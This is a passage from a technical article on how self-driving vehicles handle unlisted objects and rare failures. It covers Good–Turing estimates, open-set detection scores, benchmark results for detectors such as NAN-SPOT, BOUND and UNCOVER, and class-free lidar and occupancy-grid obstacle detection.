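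Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding assistants, which they had sorted into 538 kinds of failure. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. A 10% chance is a loose target for anything that could injure people, although coding assistants probably fail in more varied ways than a delivery robot.

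### A new city or a new season

Both the rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate assume that future encounters will come from the same mixture as past ones. If the company collected its 10,000 encounters between May and September, the 0.4% applies to the next encounter in a similar summer. It does not cover wet leaves, Halloween costumes or the Christmas trees people leave on the pavement in January. A second city might have trams, street markets or drivers who park on the pavement. The company could not learn this from the first city's records, and its estimate would look just as precise.

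Developers can correct for a change in conditions if they know how large it is. Li and colleagues extend their bound to cases where test conditions differ from conditions of use by a known ratio. If night-time crossings are twice as common in the new city, each failure at night counts double. The ratio must also have an upper limit, so weighting cannot account for trams, which never appeared in the first city's records.

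For a launch in a new city, the safest course is to restart the count, with people watching, and use the old records mainly as a source of entries for the new list. The company could also compare the new count with the old records. If 30 of the first 1,000 encounters in the new city are of types never recorded in the old one, the new-type rate is about 3%, more than seven times the rate estimated from the old records.

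### Whether the rare cases run out

Once a company has a list, a safety case and an estimate of what is missing, it can keep driving its vehicles and fix each surprise as it turns up. Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that this might never make an automated vehicle safe enough. The problem arises when surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which each kind is very rare but there are so many kinds that together they are common.

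Fixing the surprises a fleet has met helps less when the tail consists of many very rare kinds. Consider two imaginary fleets that each meet a dangerous surprise once every 1,000 hours. The first faces ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 10,000 hours. After 100,000 hours, its engineers have almost certainly seen and fixed all ten. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million hours. After the same 100,000 hours, its engineers have seen about 100 surprises, nearly all different, and fixing them all reduces the rate of surprises by only 0.1%.

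The two fleets' crash statistics look the same early on, but their Good–Turing counts differ because the first fleet soon encounters the same surprises again, while the second encounters almost every surprise only once.

Real roads probably lie somewhere between the two. If the hundredth most common kind of surprise is a quarter as common as the fiftieth, and the rest of the list follows the same pattern, the chance per mile of meeting a new kind is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the total distance driven. Driving four times as far halves that chance, and driving a hundred times as far cuts it to a tenth. A fleet that quadruples in size as its total mileage quadruples would then meet half as many new surprises per mile but twice as many per day, so the public could see more strange incidents in the news even as each vehicle became safer.

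In *Edge Cases*, Koopman gives two more reasons for doubt. The world keeps changing, so new kinds of surprise appear while engineers work on the old ones, and retraining to fix a problem sometimes fails. He concedes that developers don't have to catch every rare case, only enough that the remaining risk is acceptable, but he thinks this is easily a decade away, if it can be done at all. In the meantime, robotaxi companies rely on people who help the vehicles remotely, which he describes as an admission of defeat on this point. It could equally be a sensible way to operate while the number of unhandled rare cases shrinks.

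The opposing view is that fleet data and simulation reduce what the list omits fast enough. A large fleet covers in a week what a test team covers in years, and customers' cars go to places where test teams don't. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that only data from customers' vehicles can show how common each scenario is. A commenter on *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that once a product is reliable enough to sell, the income pays for making it more reliable.

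The method that Reichenbächer and colleagues propose handles unmodelled categories poorly. To save bandwidth, each car would send only a description of its drive, built from a fixed set of manoeuvres such as "changes lane" or "decelerates". This suits cars that cut in on one another, but a loose horse would have to be described in the same vocabulary or be dropped from the data before anyone saw it. A fleet is much better at finding missing categories if it also sends back raw images from moments when a car braked hard or a person took over.

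Engineers can use simulation to turn one surprising incident into thousands of variations. After a robot tangles with a dog's lead, they can test long leads, short leads, two dogs and poor light without hurting anyone. ISO 21448 includes this kind of random variation among its methods for finding unknown scenarios. It works best for scenarios close to known ones, because a simulator contains only the objects that someone has built for it.

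The strongest argument for fleet data is that one fix can cover many cases. In the arithmetic for the second fleet, each fix removed exactly one of 100,000 kinds of surprise. If training on a few loose animals teaches a system to be careful around all of them, the tail shrinks much faster. The X-World experiments suggest that such learning carries over, but incompletely, since the detector did worse on wheelchair designs it had not seen in training.

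An operator can measure how far fixes carry over by counting, separately for each city, the dangerous surprises per million miles that are of a kind it has never recorded. If this rate falls about as fast as the mileage grows, fixing cases as they appear may be enough. If it levels off while the remaining risk is still too high, the vehicle will need a safe way to handle things that no one has listed.

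## Building classifiers that can answer "unknown"

One way to handle objects outside a classifier's class list is to let it answer "unknown". Developers usually score how unfamiliar each object looks and set a threshold above which the system gives that answer instead of choosing a class. These methods have improved since 2020, but in tests from 2025 and 2026 even the best detectors missed more than half of the unknown objects. A much better detector would still produce mostly false alarms on the road, because dangerous unknown objects are rare.

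### Why a closed-set classifier always picks a class

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, called a logit. A higher logit means a better match. The softmax function then turns the logits *s* into shares of a total of 1:

*p*(class *i*) = exp(*sᵢ*) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s_N*))

Suppose a car's classifier has three classes: car, pedestrian and cyclist. A deer steps into the road, and its thin legs and long body match "cyclist" a little better than the other two.

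| | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits for the deer | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Softmax share | 1.7% | 4.7% | 93.6% |
| Logits for a real cyclist | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Softmax share | 1.7% | 4.7% | 93.6% |

The real cyclist matches every class better than the deer does, but the shares are identical because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The 93.6% means only that the deer looks more like a cyclist than like a car or a pedestrian, not that it looks much like a cyclist.

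Some detectors avoid softmax and give each class its own yes-or-no score, so that every score can be low at once, but the benefit is limited. Dhamija and colleagues, who found a detector labeling an elephant as a cow, also tested RetinaNet, which scores classes this way. It too reported a cow that wasn't there, with a confidence of 0.77.

### Open-space risk

Walter Scheirer and colleagues gave the problem a formal description in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). A classifier divides up all possible inputs, including regions far from any training example, which they called open space. *Open-space risk* is the share of the territory a classifier assigns to a known class that lies in open space:

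open-space risk = open space labelled as the class / all space labelled as the class

For example, a classifier might separate pedestrians from cyclists by speed alone, labelling anything faster than 2.5 metres a second a cyclist. The cyclists in its training data rode at between 2.5 and 9 metres a second. If the sensor can measure speeds up to 100 metres a second, the "cyclist" label covers a range of 97.5. The 91 above the fastest training cyclist is open space, so the risk is 91 / 97.5, or 93%. Adding an upper limit of 10 metres a second reduces the risk to 1 / 7.5, or 13%, and the classifier still recognises every cyclist it was trained on.

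Real classifiers use hundreds of features instead of one, but many draw the same kind of boundary, with a limit on only one side. Dhamija and colleagues point out that neither separate yes-or-no scores nor a background class bounds open-space risk. A deer, for example, may resemble a cyclist more than anything in the background class.

### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

The simplest method uses the softmax shares that the classifier already produces, and labels an object unknown if the highest share is below a threshold *t*:

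unknown if max *p*(class *i*) < *t*

A threshold of 70% works for an object with logits of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.1, whose highest share is only 37%, but it fails for the deer. In *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021) showed sheep to a detector that had never seen one. It labelled them cows and horses with confidences of 90% to 98%, so the threshold would have failed there too.

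The energy score goes back to the logits and keeps the information that softmax throws away:

*E* = −log(exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s_N*))

The deer has an energy of −5.1 and the real cyclist −10.1, so a threshold of −7 separates them. A high energy means nothing on the class list matches well. But the score depends on the classifier giving unfamiliar objects low logits, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that.

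A third method measures distance. Inside the network, each object is represented by a list of features, *x*. Developers calculate the average features of each class, *μ*, and how widely they spread, *Σ*, and then find the distance from a new object to the nearest class:

*D*² = min over classes of (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

With only one feature, this is the square of the number of standard deviations from the average. If cyclists average 4 on some feature with a standard deviation of 0.5, an object that scores 7 is six standard deviations away and probably isn't a cyclist. This method can fail because a network learns features that separate its own classes. If antlers never helped to distinguish cyclists from cars, the network may not represent them, and the deer can score close to the cyclist average.

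Miller and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by training their detector to gather each class's logits tightly around a fixed point, which leaves more empty space between classes. They then fit a flexible statistical model to each cluster and reject any object that is improbable under every model. This rejected unknown objects more reliably than running the detector several times and comparing the answers, a common alternative that can slow detection from 30 frames a second to 5.

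The fourth method trains the classifier on sample outliers. For each labelled object *x* of class *y*, the classifier is penalised for a low share on the right class. For each outlier *x*′, the penalty is smallest when the shares are equal:

loss = −log *p*(*y* | *x*) − (*λ* / *N*) × Σ log *p*(class *i* | *x*′)

*λ* controls how much the outliers count. With three classes, the classifier learns to give each outlier a probability of about a third for every class, which a simple threshold can catch. Roy's team used a related method for rare skin conditions. If the outliers are deer, dogs and cattle, the classifier will probably do better on a loose goat, but there is much less reason to expect improvement on a mattress.

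### How testers compare the scores

A tester can vary the threshold from strict to lenient and plot the share of unknown objects the system flags against the share of known objects it flags by mistake. The usual summary is the area under this curve, AUROC, which equals the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen unknown object as less familiar than a randomly chosen known one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

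A stricter measure is the false-alarm rate at a 95% detection rate, or FPR95. The tester sets the threshold so that the system flags 95% of the unknown objects, then counts the share of known objects it wrongly flags. Many papers instead treat the known objects as the ones to detect, so their FPR95 is the share of unknown objects the system wrongly accepts when it correctly accepts 95% of known ones. A reader comparing two papers has to check which definition each one uses.

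A classifier with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If the scores of known and unknown objects follow two bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 95% corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 25% at a 95% detection rate. Cutting false alarms to 5% at the same detection rate requires an AUROC of 99%.

These measures suit a classifier that receives one object at a time. A detector also has to find the object, so testers add the detection rate for unknown objects, the average precision on them, and the number of times the detector gives an unknown object a known label. Dhamija and colleagues introduced another measure, Wilderness Impact, in 2020. It divides the number of false detections caused by unknown objects by the number of all detections of known classes, which shows how much a detector's precision drops when it moves from a closed test set to images that include unknown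 objects.

### Results from 2020 to 2026

In 2020 Dhamija and colleagues set the first formal rules for testing detectors on unknown objects. They compared several designs, and each one made errors like the one with the elephant.

YOLO detectors give each region an "objectness" score, which their developers described as the probability that the region contains a known object. Dhamija and colleagues found that the score was also high for many unknown objects, an observation that later proved useful. The detectors had learned something about what objects look like in general, even though no one had trained them to.

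The detector NAN-SPOT, presented in *Beyond Known Objects*, uses the same idea. It starts with an ordinary trained detector and looks at the activity inside the network's last hidden layer. The negative-aware norm divides the total activity by the number of active units:

NAN = (|*z*₁| + … + |*z_d*|) / number of *z* values above zero

A layer with values 3, 0, 0 and 1 has a norm of 2, which is its total of 4 divided by its 2 nonzero values. A layer with values 1, 1, 1 and 1 has the same total but a norm of 1, because all 4 values are nonzero. Concentrated activity therefore gives a higher norm, which tends to indicate an object of some kind. A small add-on model combines the norm with the detector's confidence and the size and position of the box. It labels a region unknown if the region looks like an object but matches no known class.

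The team relabelled 890 everyday photographs to make COCO-Open, then tested NAN-SPOT on it. The photographs contain 4,943 objects from 80 known classes and 1,853 objects outside those classes. The table compares NAN-SPOT with four earlier detectors.

| Detector | Detection rate, unknown objects | Unknown objects given a known label | Mean AP, known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 13.5% | 3,755 | 45.7 |
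| CAT | 9.6% | 4,131 | 49.9 |
| PROB | 37.6% | 1,855 | 48.4 |
| HYP-OW | 37.5% | 881 | 48.6 |
| NAN-SPOT | 39.2% | 308 | 49.3 |

Some counts in the third column exceed the number of unknown objects, presumably because a detector can draw several boxes on one object. NAN-SPOT's clearest advantage is in that column, where it made about a third as many errors as HYP-OW. Its detection rate is only slightly better than PROB's, and it still missed about three in five unknown objects, though an object counts as detected only if the box also fits well.

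The norm contributes fairly little. When the team removed it, the detection rate fell from 39.2% to 37.4%, about the same as PROB's. Much of the benefit seems to come from the add-on, which learned from about 400 images in which people had labelled unknown objects. In that respect NAN-SPOT resembles methods that train on sample outliers. Training the add-on takes only a minute or two, while each of the other four needed at least 140 hours of processor time.

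*Beyond Proposals* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, inconsistent labels for a single object. A typical detector draws dozens of overlapping boxes around each object and classifies each one separately, so it can label the same deer "cyclist" in one box and "unknown" in the next. Shifting a box by a few pixels can change the label. Their system, OCSI-Net, groups boxes that overlap by at least 60% and calculates a version of the energy score for the whole region they cover. If the region matches no known class well enough, the system removes the known labels from every box in the group.

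They tested OCSI-Net on unfamiliar animals, vehicles, birds and traffic signs. Average precision for the unknown objects was 38.6, 19.8, 40.5 and 13.0 respectively, compared with 33.0, 14.4, 27.0 and 9.9 for OpenDet, the detector they had started from. An older detector, FCOS, did better than OCSI-Net on unknown animals, with 41.8, but much worse on known ones. To reward a balance between the two, Tang and colleagues used the harmonic mean:

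*H* = 2 × AP(known) × AP(unknown) / (AP(known) + AP(unknown))

OCSI-Net averaged 34.12 on this measure and OpenDet averaged 27.29. The reported improvement of "6.83%" is the difference in points, which is a relative improvement of about 25%.

The method that did well on birds found few of the unfamiliar traffic signs, so such results may not carry over to other kinds of objects. OCSI-Net also used a separate threshold for each division of the classes into known and unknown. A carmaker would have to choose one threshold without knowing which unknown objects its cars will encounter.

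### "Unknown animal" instead of "unknown"

A bare "unknown" label, like the fallback class in Tempe, gives the planner no clue about how the object will move. *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2025), from the team behind NAN-SPOT, presents BOUND, a detector that can label a deer "unknown animal" and a construction barrier "unknown obstacle". A car could then wait for the deer, which may run, and steer round the barrier, which won't move.

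BOUND arranges its classes in a tree, with specific classes such as "horse" under broader ones such as "animal". It adjusts the score of each specific class by that of its parent:

adjusted score = own score × (parent's score)^*α*

The detector learns a separate *α* for each class. If a deer scores 0.9 for "animal" and 0.2 for "horse", and *α* is 1, the adjusted score for "horse" is only 0.18. BOUND stops at "animal" and reports the deer as an unknown member of that group.

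The training also has to stop the detector from treating unlabelled objects as background. BOUND divides a fixed total of objectness among all the candidate boxes in an image. This favours the labelled objects but doesn't force every unlabelled object's score to zero. If an unlabelled region looks enough like "animal" or another broad class, the training treats it as a possible object.

In the standard tests, BOUND found between 21% and 28% of the unknown objects, a few points more than PROB. The accuracy of its broad labels varied widely. Of the unknown objects it found, it placed between 15% and 30% in the right group on one division of the classes, but only 4% or 5% on another. On LVIS, a dataset with about 1,200 classes, it placed 79.5% correctly with a shallow tree and 38.1% with a deeper one.

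These percentages cover only the unknown objects that BOUND found. In the best case on LVIS, it found 26.8% of the unknown objects, so it found and placed in the right group about 21% of all unknown objects (0.268 × 0.795). In the first standard test, the share was about 6%.

The scores were very low because that division put similar classes together, so a detector trained on animals but no food had no way to learn what food looks like in general. A developer can get useful broad labels only for groups that the training data already represents. The broad labels are also a fixed list, and a wrong one could do more harm than a plain "unknown". If the system labelled a person crouching under a blanket "unknown debris", the car might pass much closer than if the label were only "unknown".

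### When dangerous unknowns are rare

Suppose that 1 in every 100,000 objects a car tracks is a dangerous unknown, and that a detector flags 95% of these and 5% of everything else. By the standards of current research, that would be outstanding. Out of 100,000 objects:

true alarms = 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

false alarms = 0.05 × 99,999 ≈ 5,000

The car gets about 5,300 false alarms for each true one. If it tracks 2,000 objects an hour in a busy city, it raises 100 false alarms an hour and meets a dangerous unknown about once every 50 hours. The same arithmetic applies to detecting network intrusions, but a car has seconds at most to respond.

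Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more of the dangerous unknowns. Suppose the developer wants one alarm in ten to be real. If the scores follow the bell curves described earlier, a threshold strict enough to achieve this would catch only about 20% of the dangerous unknowns.

A better approach is to report only unknown objects that could affect driving, as Bunel, Guériau and colleagues (2024) do in *Addressing Open-set Object Detection for Autonomous Driving perception*. Their detector checks a strip of the image around the bottom of each bounding box and keeps the object only if more than 40% of the strip is road, pavement or other ground that people or vehicles could use. For example, it reports a ball in the street but ignores one on a balcony.

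If only one tracked object in twenty is in a place where it matters, false alarms fall from 5,000 to 250. Requiring a separate check that also has a 5% false-alarm rate, perhaps using another sensor, cuts them to about 13. The car would then get around 14 false alarms for each true one.

This assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely. Both may flag a person in a dinosaur costume as unknown. Many of the false alarms will also be partly right, because the object is unknown but harmless, such as a new kind of litter bin. Both checks may flag such objects every time.

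Bunel and colleagues argue that precision matters more than the detection rate for a car's object detector, because false detections disturb the car's decisions. This is reasonable for a camera used alongside other sensors, but much riskier if the camera is the only sensor that could have detected the object, or if the other sensors' software relies on the same class list.

### Limits of the tests

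People can label an unknown object for a test only if they recognise it as an object. The easiest way to build a test is to take an ordinary dataset, declare some of its classes unknown and remove them from the training images. Miller and colleagues did this with 5 of the 20 classes in one dataset and 30 of the 80 in another. The results measure how a detector handles things that other developers had chosen to name, such as sheep.

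These unknown objects may be easier to find than the ones that matter most, because detectors tend to miss things that don't resemble any known class. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this bias in BOUND and similar detectors. A detector trained to recognize cows is more likely to find a sheep, which looks similar, than a sheet of clear plastic blowing across the road.

It's also unclear what a perfect score would require. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (Hosoya and colleagues, 2022) argues that finding "any unseen object" is not a well-defined task, because an unknown object can be anything. Bunel and colleagues point out that a car's wheels are objects, and so are the nuts that hold them on. A detector that boxed every nut would be correct in one sense but useless for driving. For this reason, the COCO-Open team removed ambiguous pictures, such as one of a bowl of soup in which each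 vegetable might count as a separate object.

Hosoya and colleagues limit the task to unknown members of a named group, such as animals. Testers can then calculate average precision for unknown objects in the usual way, as Tang and colleagues did. This makes the scores meaningful, but it assumes that someone has named the right group, because missing an object outside that group doesn't lower the score.

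*A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises earlier driving studies for comparing only a few kinds of detector in a limited range of conditions.

### Failures that look normal

All the scores above look for something unusual in the input. *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* (Banerjee and Gupta, ICLR 2026) argues that these scores miss some failures. It defines unknown unknowns as situations that arise in use but never occurred in development or testing, and claims that they come from changes in how the system behaves, without any shift in the data distribution.

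A hypothetical example is a delivery van with worn brakes. Its speeds, pedal positions and rates of slowing are all within their usual ranges, but pressing the pedal halfway now slows the van less than it used to. A monitor that checks for unusual readings would find nothing, while one that predicts how the van should respond to the pedal would detect the difference.

Banerjee and Gupta used readings taken over time by several sensors to build eight test sets with both familiar anomalies and unknown unknowns. Existing detectors did much worse on these. Their own method learns a model of the system's behaviour from the data and checks whether new readings fit it. They report that it beat the existing detectors on all eight sets.

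They also found that two common practices had made earlier detectors look better than they were. Testers had used the correct answers to turn some misses into successes and had tuned thresholds on the test data. With both advantages, even simple methods with no training could match the leading detectors.

The claim that the data don't shift needs qualifying. If the method can use the readings to distinguish failures from normal operation, the readings must differ in some way. They differ in how they relate to one another over time, which many detectors don't check. The tests also didn't use camera images, so they are weak evidence about missing object categories.

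However, some evidence suggests that perception has a similar problem. In *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll (2025) compared two models that had learned the same lidar task in different ways and looked for places where they disagreed. This revealed whole categories of failure, most often in scenes that seemed normal, so a detector that flags only strange-looking scenes would probably have missed many of them. Comparing two models does not require anyone to label the failures in advance, but it cannot reveal a mistake that both models make.

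### Open-vocabulary and vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, often collected from the internet, that cover far more kinds of object than any driving dataset. An *open-vocabulary detector* uses such a model to look for whatever a person types. If a mattress causes a crash, an engineer can add "mattress" to the prompts the next day without collecting thousands of labelled examples.

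Zhang and colleagues point out that open-vocabulary detectors assume someone will supply text prompts when the system is running, whereas a car has to find unknown objects without any description of them. The prompts then serve as the class list, so an engineer still has to think of including "mattress" for the detector to look for one.

These detectors can also force a choice in the same way. A common design measures how similar an image region is to each prompt, multiplies the similarities by a large number such as 100, and applies softmax. Suppose the prompts are "car", "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and the deer's similarities are 0.21, 0.22 and 0.27. None of these is a strong match, but the result is:

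*p*(cyclist) = exp(27) / (exp(21) + exp(22) + exp(27)) ≈ 99%

Adding "deer" to the prompts would fix this case. A developer could use ten thousand prompts, which would leave far fewer things without a name. But each extra prompt is another possible wrong match, and someone has to decide how the car should respond to each label. A prompt such as "unknown object" might help, although people rarely describe things that way in captions, so the model may have learned little about what the phrase should match.

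Large pretrained models can also help without prompts. OCSI-Net uses one called DINOv3 to turn each region of an image into features, which the classifier compares with its known classes. In the bird tests, adding the component that groups boxes and uses these features raised average precision for unknown birds from 27.0 to about 33.8. Because the grouping and the features were added together, it's unclear how much of the gain came from DINOv3. The complete system still scored only 13.0 on unfamiliar traffic signs, so broad pretraining had not solved the problem there.

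Tang and colleagues note that vision-language methods have concentrated on expanding the vocabulary and still mostly evaluate one box at a time. Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful about these models and suggest using them during training. A model that has learned that deer and horses are both animals could help label unlabelled objects in the training images, and the finished detector might then need no prompts.

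A vision-language model that writes free text doesn't have to choose from a fixed list of classes. An engineer could ask it to describe anything on the road that might be dangerous, and it might well reply that a deer is standing in the left lane. The software would still have to turn that sentence into a position, a speed and a predicted path, several times a second. The model could also confidently describe the deer as a cyclist, or leave it out. Developers would need to measure how often that happens, and they would learn little from tests on deer about how the model handles objects that no one thought to test.

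For now, open-vocabulary models may be safer to use for searching recordings after a drive, when a slow or wrong answer does less harm. Bogdoll and colleagues' Mcity Data Engine (2025) uses them to select recordings for improving a detector. An engineer who learns of one incident with a mattress can search for others, and the results become labelled examples for the detector's next version.

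## Detecting obstacles without naming them

*Class-free detection* means detecting that something occupies space without deciding what it is. It lets a car avoid a sofa in its lane without having a class for sofas. It can also catch many other unmodelled categories, such as ladders and loose horses, because they all stick up from the road. But engineers still have to define what counts as an obstacle, usually something solid that rises above the road surface and exceeds a minimum size. This definition excludes holes and closed lanes.

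### Grouping lidar points above the road

Autoware, an open-source driving system, combines a trained lidar detector with a class-free one. The standard trained detector has five classes: cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes the class-free detector, which removes the lidar points that belong to the ground, groups the remaining points into clusters, outlines each cluster and passes it to the tracker as an object.

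To remove the ground, the software divides the scan into sectors that fan out from the vehicle and checks the slope and height of the points in each one (Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues, *Autoware in Construction*, 2026). If a point is 2 metres beyond the last and 10 centimetres higher, the slope between them is about 3 degrees, so the new point is probably road. If it is 5 centimetres further away and 40 centimetres higher, the slope is about 83 degrees, and the point probably belongs to the front of the sofa.

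*Lisco* (2017), which presents a fast clustering method, gives the usual rule for grouping points. Two points belong together if they are within a set distance of each other, and a cluster needs a minimum number of points. Ground points must be removed before clustering because they would otherwise link everything standing on the road into one cluster.

A fixed limit works badly at long range. If a lidar takes a reading every 0.2 degrees, neighbouring points on the sofa are 3.5 centimetres apart at 10 metres and 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres. With a limit of 30 centimetres, the distant sofa breaks up into fragments that may be too small to count. *Adaptive Denoising-Enhanced LiDAR Odometry for Degeneration Resilience in Diverse Terrains* (2023) adjusts the limit with distance, and *ACZ-GSeg* (2026) divides the scan into zones to handle the same thinning of points during ground removal.

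Engineers can also lower the minimum number of points, but then the system counts stray readings as obstacles. *HALO* (2025), which describes a safety system for autonomous racing, notes that a car may swerve to avoid something that appears for only a fraction of a second. A middle setting makes both errors less common but doesn't eliminate them.

The lidar detector in *TUM autonomous motorsport* (2022) was trained only on race vehicles, so the team added clustering to detect debris on the track.

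False alarms can push developers back to relying on recognised objects. In a GitHub thread about Autoware running in a driving simulator, the planner was receiving obstacle points directly, and some were false, apparently because of a steep road. A developer replied that the team had switched the planner to using the objects that perception recognised, and that ground removal on steep roads still needed work. The switch removes the false obstacles, but that planner also misses any real obstacle whose points never became an object.

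### Occupancy grids

An occupancy grid divides the area around a vehicle into small cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied. Unlike a single scan, it accumulates evidence. *Collaborative Grid Mapping for Moving Object Tracking Evaluation* (2023) treats lidar points on the ground as evidence of free space and points above it as evidence of "unclassified occupancy". The update follows Bayes' rule:

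odds after = odds before × *P*(reading | occupied) / *P*(reading | free)

Suppose a lidar beam returns from an occupied cell 80% of the time and gives a false return from a free one 20% of the time. Each return then multiplies the odds of occupancy by 4, and each beam that passes through divides them by 4.

| Reading | Odds that the cell is occupied | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
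| Return | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Return | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Beam passes through | 4 to 1 | 80% |

One stray reading therefore does little harm, but accumulated evidence can make the grid slow to change. After ten beams have passed through an empty cell, the odds that it is occupied are about 1 to a million. If a ladder then falls off a van into that cell, it takes ten returns to bring the probability back to 50%. At ten scans a second, that takes one second, during which a car on a motorway travels about 30 metres. Developers can limit this delay by capping the odds. If the odds can't fall below 1 to 64, three returns bring the cell to 50% and two more to 94%.

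The formula also assumes that each reading is independent. Three scans of the same puff of exhaust are not independent, but they still raise a new cell's probability of being occupied to 98%.

A grid can also record where the car has no information. Autoware uses its grid mainly to find these blind spots, from which something could emerge. A list of detected objects cannot show whether a space is empty or hidden behind a parked van.

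*An Efficient Approach to Generate Safe Drivable Space by LiDAR-Camera-HDmap Fusion* (2024) presents grids and maps of drivable space as ways to avoid the problem of unknown classes. Its ground removal is meant to remove the road without also removing things such as snow piles and small animals.

### Learned occupancy from cameras

A single camera image doesn't measure distance, so a camera-based system has to learn to estimate which parts of the space around the car are occupied. It divides that space into small cubes, called voxels, and estimates the contents of each one. *DSOcc* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates this into two questions, whether a voxel is occupied and what class of thing occupies it. It uses estimated depth to calculate how likely each voxel is to be occupied, then uses an existing image-labelling model to help identify the class.

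Voxels can describe awkward shapes that a box cannot. If an excavator is parked beside the road with its arm across the lane, a box around the whole machine also includes the empty space under the arm, while voxels can mark the arm alone.

However, *LOC* (2025) and *O3N* (2026) both report that most occupancy prediction models train on a fixed list of classes. If a model can label a voxel "empty", it may label a sofa unlike anything in its training data as empty space. Both papers propose open-vocabulary models, which depend on prompts just as open-vocabulary detectors do.

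These models may also do worse in unfamiliar places or on a different car. According to *OccAny* (2026), existing methods depend on labels from the setting where they will be used and on the exact arrangement of the cameras. OccAny works with uncalibrated cameras in new settings and beat general-purpose geometry models on two urban datasets, but it was only "competitive" with models that had learned from those datasets without human labels.

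### UNCOVER and the objectness score

Camera detectors can also score how likely a region is to contain an object of any kind. YOLO's objectness score does this only as a side effect of training on known objects. For UNCOVER, which dates from December 2024, Schmarje and colleagues designed a score for this purpose. They called it an occupancy score, but it applies to regions of an image, not to cells in space:

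occupancy score = area of the predicted box that labelled objects cover / area of the predicted box

Suppose the detector draws a box across the gap between a car and a van, and each vehicle fills 45% of the box, so the target for the occupancy score is 90%. If each vehicle's own box is the same size as the detector's, the usual measure of fit, which divides the overlap of two boxes by their combined area, gives only 29% for either vehicle (0.45 / 1.55). Detectors tend to draw poor boxes around unfamiliar objects, so a score that rewards a good fit can suppress the detections that matter here.

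Schmarje and colleagues also added a class for unknown objects to the eight driving classes. To train the detector on this class, they combined street scenes with everyday photographs from other datasets, which contain many more kinds of labelled object. The finished detector outputs anything it places in the new class. It also keeps weak detections that have a high enough occupancy score and labels them unknown.

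The table compares detection rates for unknown objects when the same detector uses different scores. Each detector could report up to 100 unknown objects per image.

| Test images | YOLOX's own score | Fit of the box | Occupancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 13.2% | 11.7% | 15.7% |
| BDD100K | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 48.6% | 52.5% | 58.6% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
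| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 75.6% | 73.3% | 77.8% |

The largest gain was on Lost and Found, whose unknown objects include small items of lost cargo. In BDD100K, the unknown objects were traffic signs and traffic lights, so the result there is weak evidence about obstacle detection. In Cityscapes, they were objects such as bins and bags, often small and half hidden, and the detector missed most of them.

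Shadows and road markings can also look like objects in a camera image. On a flat road, depth increases steadily towards the top of the image, while on an upright object it barely changes. UNCOVER's optional depth filter therefore rejects a nearby box unless at least 30% of its pixels show little change in depth. It keeps distant boxes, where the difference is too small to measure.

Across six detectors and two datasets, the filter cut the false alarm rate by an average of 18.4% and raised the detection rate by 4.1%, both in relative terms. The detection rate rose because removing ghosts freed places among the 100 reports. One of the twelve comparisons lists a change from 0.5 to 2.8 as a 44% fall. The 0.5 seems to be a misprint for 5.0, which would fit that percentage. The filter also cannot reliably distinguish a steel plate lying flat on the road from a road marking, because the two would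 have much the same depth pattern.

In some of these tests, a detector given a long list of object names did better than UNCOVER. Schmarje and colleagues asked language models which objects might appear in driving scenes and gave the names to Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector. It found 74% of the unknown objects in Lost and Found and 31% of those in Cityscapes, with fewer false alarms than the version of UNCOVER in the table. But Grounding DINO was too slow to run in real time, while UNCOVER processed 26 images a second. On this evidence, the case for detecting objects without naming them, as UNCOVER does, rested partly on speed, and faster hardware could weaken it.

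### DriveOSS

In October 2026, Yan and colleagues presented DriveOSS, which tests whether systems can pick out unlisted objects in lidar scans. The dataset contains 12,661 scans with matching images from six cameras, recorded in 52 scenes that include night, rain and snow. Eight of its 19 known classes are road users: car, truck, other vehicle, bicycle, motorcycle, person, bicyclist and motorcyclist. The rest are surfaces and fixtures such as road, pavement, fence, vegetation and pole.

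Yan and colleagues labeled the scans by starting with the output of a model trained on another dataset. Annotators corrected that output by hand, point by point, and at least one other person checked each sequence. Outliers are points on unlisted physical obstacles that are on or beside the drivable surface. The models trained only on scenes without outliers.

The best model, LIDO, had an AUROC of 91.7%, but to catch 95% of outlier points it would have had to flag 33% of known points too. Outlier points are rare, at about 300 per scan, so false alarms far outnumbered correct detections. The 1.07% overlap reported earlier works out to roughly 90 wrongly flagged points for every correct one. Letting LIDO label points as outliers also cut its average overlap on known classes from 41.0% to 23.0% on the same scenes, because it wrongly flagged so many known points.

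Adding camera images did not consistently help. When one model also used a camera, its overlap on known classes rose by 13 points in ordinary scenes but fell by nearly 3 points in the scenes with outliers.

These results are poor, but they apply to models that first sort every point into 19 classes and then look for points that fit none of them well. Yan and colleagues didn't test clustering the points above the road surface, which might have easily found many of the chairs, ladders and boxes. The benchmark also scores one scan at a time, so a system gains nothing by combining evidence from several scans.

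### What class-free detection misses or misreads

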